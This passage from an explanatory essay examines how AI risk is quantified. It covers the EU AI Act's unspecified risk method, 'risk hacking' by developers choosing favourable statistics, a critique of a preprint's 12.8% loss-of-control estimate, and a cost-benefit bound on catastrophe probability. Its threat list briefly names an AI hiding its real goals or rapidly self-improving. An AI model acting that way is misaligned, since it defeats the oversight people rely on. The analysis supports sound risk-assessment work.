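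They suggest that regulators could require developers to build the models, independent experts could audit them, and regulators could compare the results with limits set in advance. Regulators would then have to say which statistic the limits apply to, as the nuclear regulator did.

### The EU's rules don't choose an estimator

The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The Act doesn't say how to combine the two, though the definition sounds like an expected loss. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) found no specific method for calculating risk in any of the official documents, from the original impact assessment to the European Commission's recent guidelines.

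The gap matters because companies have to assess risk themselves. The Act prohibits systems with unacceptable risk, imposes requirements on those with high risk and leaves those with minimal risk alone. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping judges to interpret the law. But a company whose system is on the list can avoid the high-risk category if it judges that the system poses no significant risk of harm. If the system stays in the category, the company has to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, which also requires estimating that risk.

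Gasiola and colleagues show that each part of the definition leaves choices open. Whoever states a probability has to decide which event it refers to. Their example is a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which leaves listeners unsure exactly what has that chance of happening. A developer can similarly choose to report the chance of a failure on one task, which looks much better than the chance of at least one failure in a year.

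The Act leaves even more room for interpretation in how to combine probability and severity. Suppose one system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a user a minor harm, which we count as 1 unit, and another has a 1 in a million chance of causing a user's death, which we count as 10,000 units. Both have an expected harm of 0.01 units, so by that measure they are equally risky. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would presumably treat the second system as more serious.

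They warn that companies free to choose their own method could pick one that puts their system in a lower risk category, which they call "risk hacking". Reporting the most likely failure probability instead of the mean is an easy way to do this, because the company states nothing false. A regulator would have to notice that the mean is thousands of times higher, and the Act doesn't clearly require the company to calculate the mean.

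Some lawyers doubt that risk under the Act can be quantified. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and critics argue that measuring the value of a right is contradictory. Gasiola and colleagues think that quantification can be part of a wider balancing of rights, purposes and the burden of regulation. The objection applies mainly to severity, because a company can estimate how often a hiring system will discriminate against applicants without measuring the value of the right to equal treatment.

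The EU AI Act also uses probability terms that it doesn't define. It prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerable people and cause, or are "reasonably likely to cause", significant harm. A court might read "reasonably likely" as a probability of 10% or of 60%.

The most capable general-purpose models come under a separate Code of Practice, which companies can sign. Touzet and colleagues report that the Code explicitly calls for signatories to model systemic risks. In their view, several decisions about this modelling were still open at the end of 2025, including who should build the risk models, who should audit them and how to share the results.

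### A 12.8% chance of losing control?

A few researchers have published numerical estimates. A preprint posted in June 2026, which hasn't been peer reviewed, gives a median estimate of 12.8% for the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

The analysis uses a standard method from industrial safety. It lists six threats, such as an AI that rapidly improves itself or one that hides its real goals, and gives each a starting probability, typically between 5% and 30%. Two or three barriers stand between each threat and a loss of control, and each barrier typically has a 30% to 80% chance of failing. The probability that a threat leads to a loss of control is its starting probability multiplied by each barrier's chance of failing. The total is the sum of these probabilities for the six threats. A computer repeats the calculation 1,000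 times with inputs drawn at random from triangular distributions.

We can check the result with a single line of arithmetic. Give every threat a starting probability of 15% and every barrier a 50% chance of failing. Five of the threats have three barriers and one has two, so the total is

5 × 0.15 × 0.5³ + 0.15 × 0.5² ≈ 13.1%

The simulation therefore adds little to its inputs, which come from surveys and other published expert opinions. The preprint cites the simulation's agreement with expert estimates as support, but a calculation based on expert opinion is likely to agree with those estimates.

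The narrow interval is more misleading than the median. The simulation draws every input independently, so a high value for one threat tends to cancel a low value for another. But experts who are too optimistic about one threat are probably too optimistic about the rest. If the contributions of the six threats had equal spreads and always rose and fell together, the interval would be √6 (about 2.4) times as wide, running from roughly 9% to 17%. In the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, setting all six starting probabilities to their lowest values gives 8.2% and setting them to their highest gives 17.9%, both far outside the 90% interval. Six months earlier, Touzet and colleagues had complained that work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

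Choosing the median or the mean makes little difference here because the simulated distribution is narrow and almost symmetric. The choice might matter more with realistic dependencies.

The preprint also appears to misinterpret its severity score. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost, and takes this as a sign that later safeguards work well. But the formula it describes already includes the 12.8% chance of losing control, so 1.85 isn't the expected severity once control has been lost. Dividing by 0.128 gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up the severities of six consequences that can occur together. This doesn't affect the 12.8%, but a policymaker who relied on the severity score would be badly misled.

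### Would numbers be falsely precise?

People who prefer verbal grades can cite that preprint to argue that a grade such as "low" at least looks as vague as the evidence. The preprint's figure of 12.8% has three digits, although the inputs are rough guesses, and its interval suggests much more knowledge than anyone has.

In the passage on automated research that thezvi quotes from the August report, Anthropic explains that it doesn't state a probability because the probabilities are difficult to assess and it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. Touzet and colleagues, who favour numbers, accept that quantification isn't always feasible. Developers have little historical data and, unlike aircraft engineers, they don't design a model's internal workings piece by piece, so they have no blueprint for working out how it could fail.

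False precision comes from reporting a number with too many digits or too narrow a range, and a developer can avoid both. "Somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 per year, with a mean of about 1 in 2,000" is very imprecise, but a reader learns far more from it than from "low". A developer can also report a probability without consensus. If Anthropic's staff disagree about the probability, the company could publish the range of their answers, which would show outsiders how much they disagree, as a single word would not.

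The British government's National Risk Register sorts threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks into bands of likelihood and impact, then plots them on a grid. Bands suit rough knowledge and let readers compare very different threats. But they share a drawback with Anthropic's grades, because a small change in an estimate can move a threat into another band, while a large change within a band doesn't show.

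The other reply to the worry about precision is that a developer has to judge the probability anyway to decide whether to deploy the model. Anthropic says in the February report that its development and deployment of AI so far pass a "societal cost-benefit test". Such a test compares expected harms with expected benefits, which is one reason the nuclear regulator chose the mean. Anyone who claims that a risky activity passes the test implicitly puts an upper limit on its expected harm.

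We can work out the limit for given values, much as Ord and colleagues did for the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose a model will bring society benefits worth $100 billion, and the catastrophe in question would kill all 8 billion people. If we count each death as a loss of $10 million, the total loss is $80 quadrillion. The benefits outweigh the expected harm only if the probability of catastrophe is below

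$100 billion ÷ $80 quadrillion ≈ 1 in 800,000

A company that accepted these values and deployed the model would be claiming an expected probability below 1 in 800,000, even if it wrote only "very low" in its report. Its reviewers could then ask whether the evidence supports such a strong claim.

The calculation gives a limit, not an estimate, and the limit changes with the values. The calculation may also misdescribe the company's reasoning. Anthropic justifies its activities partly by what it can do at the frontier, such as making risk-reducing practices feasible and informing the world about AI. If those activities make a catastrophe caused by other developers less likely, the benefit is itself a reduction in risk, and Anthropic could accept a higher risk from its own models. For example, if it lowered the risk from other developers by 1 in 1,000, its own models could add almost 1 in 1,000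 before the total risk increased. But this justification requires two probabilities instead of one, and the word "low" doesn't show which is larger.
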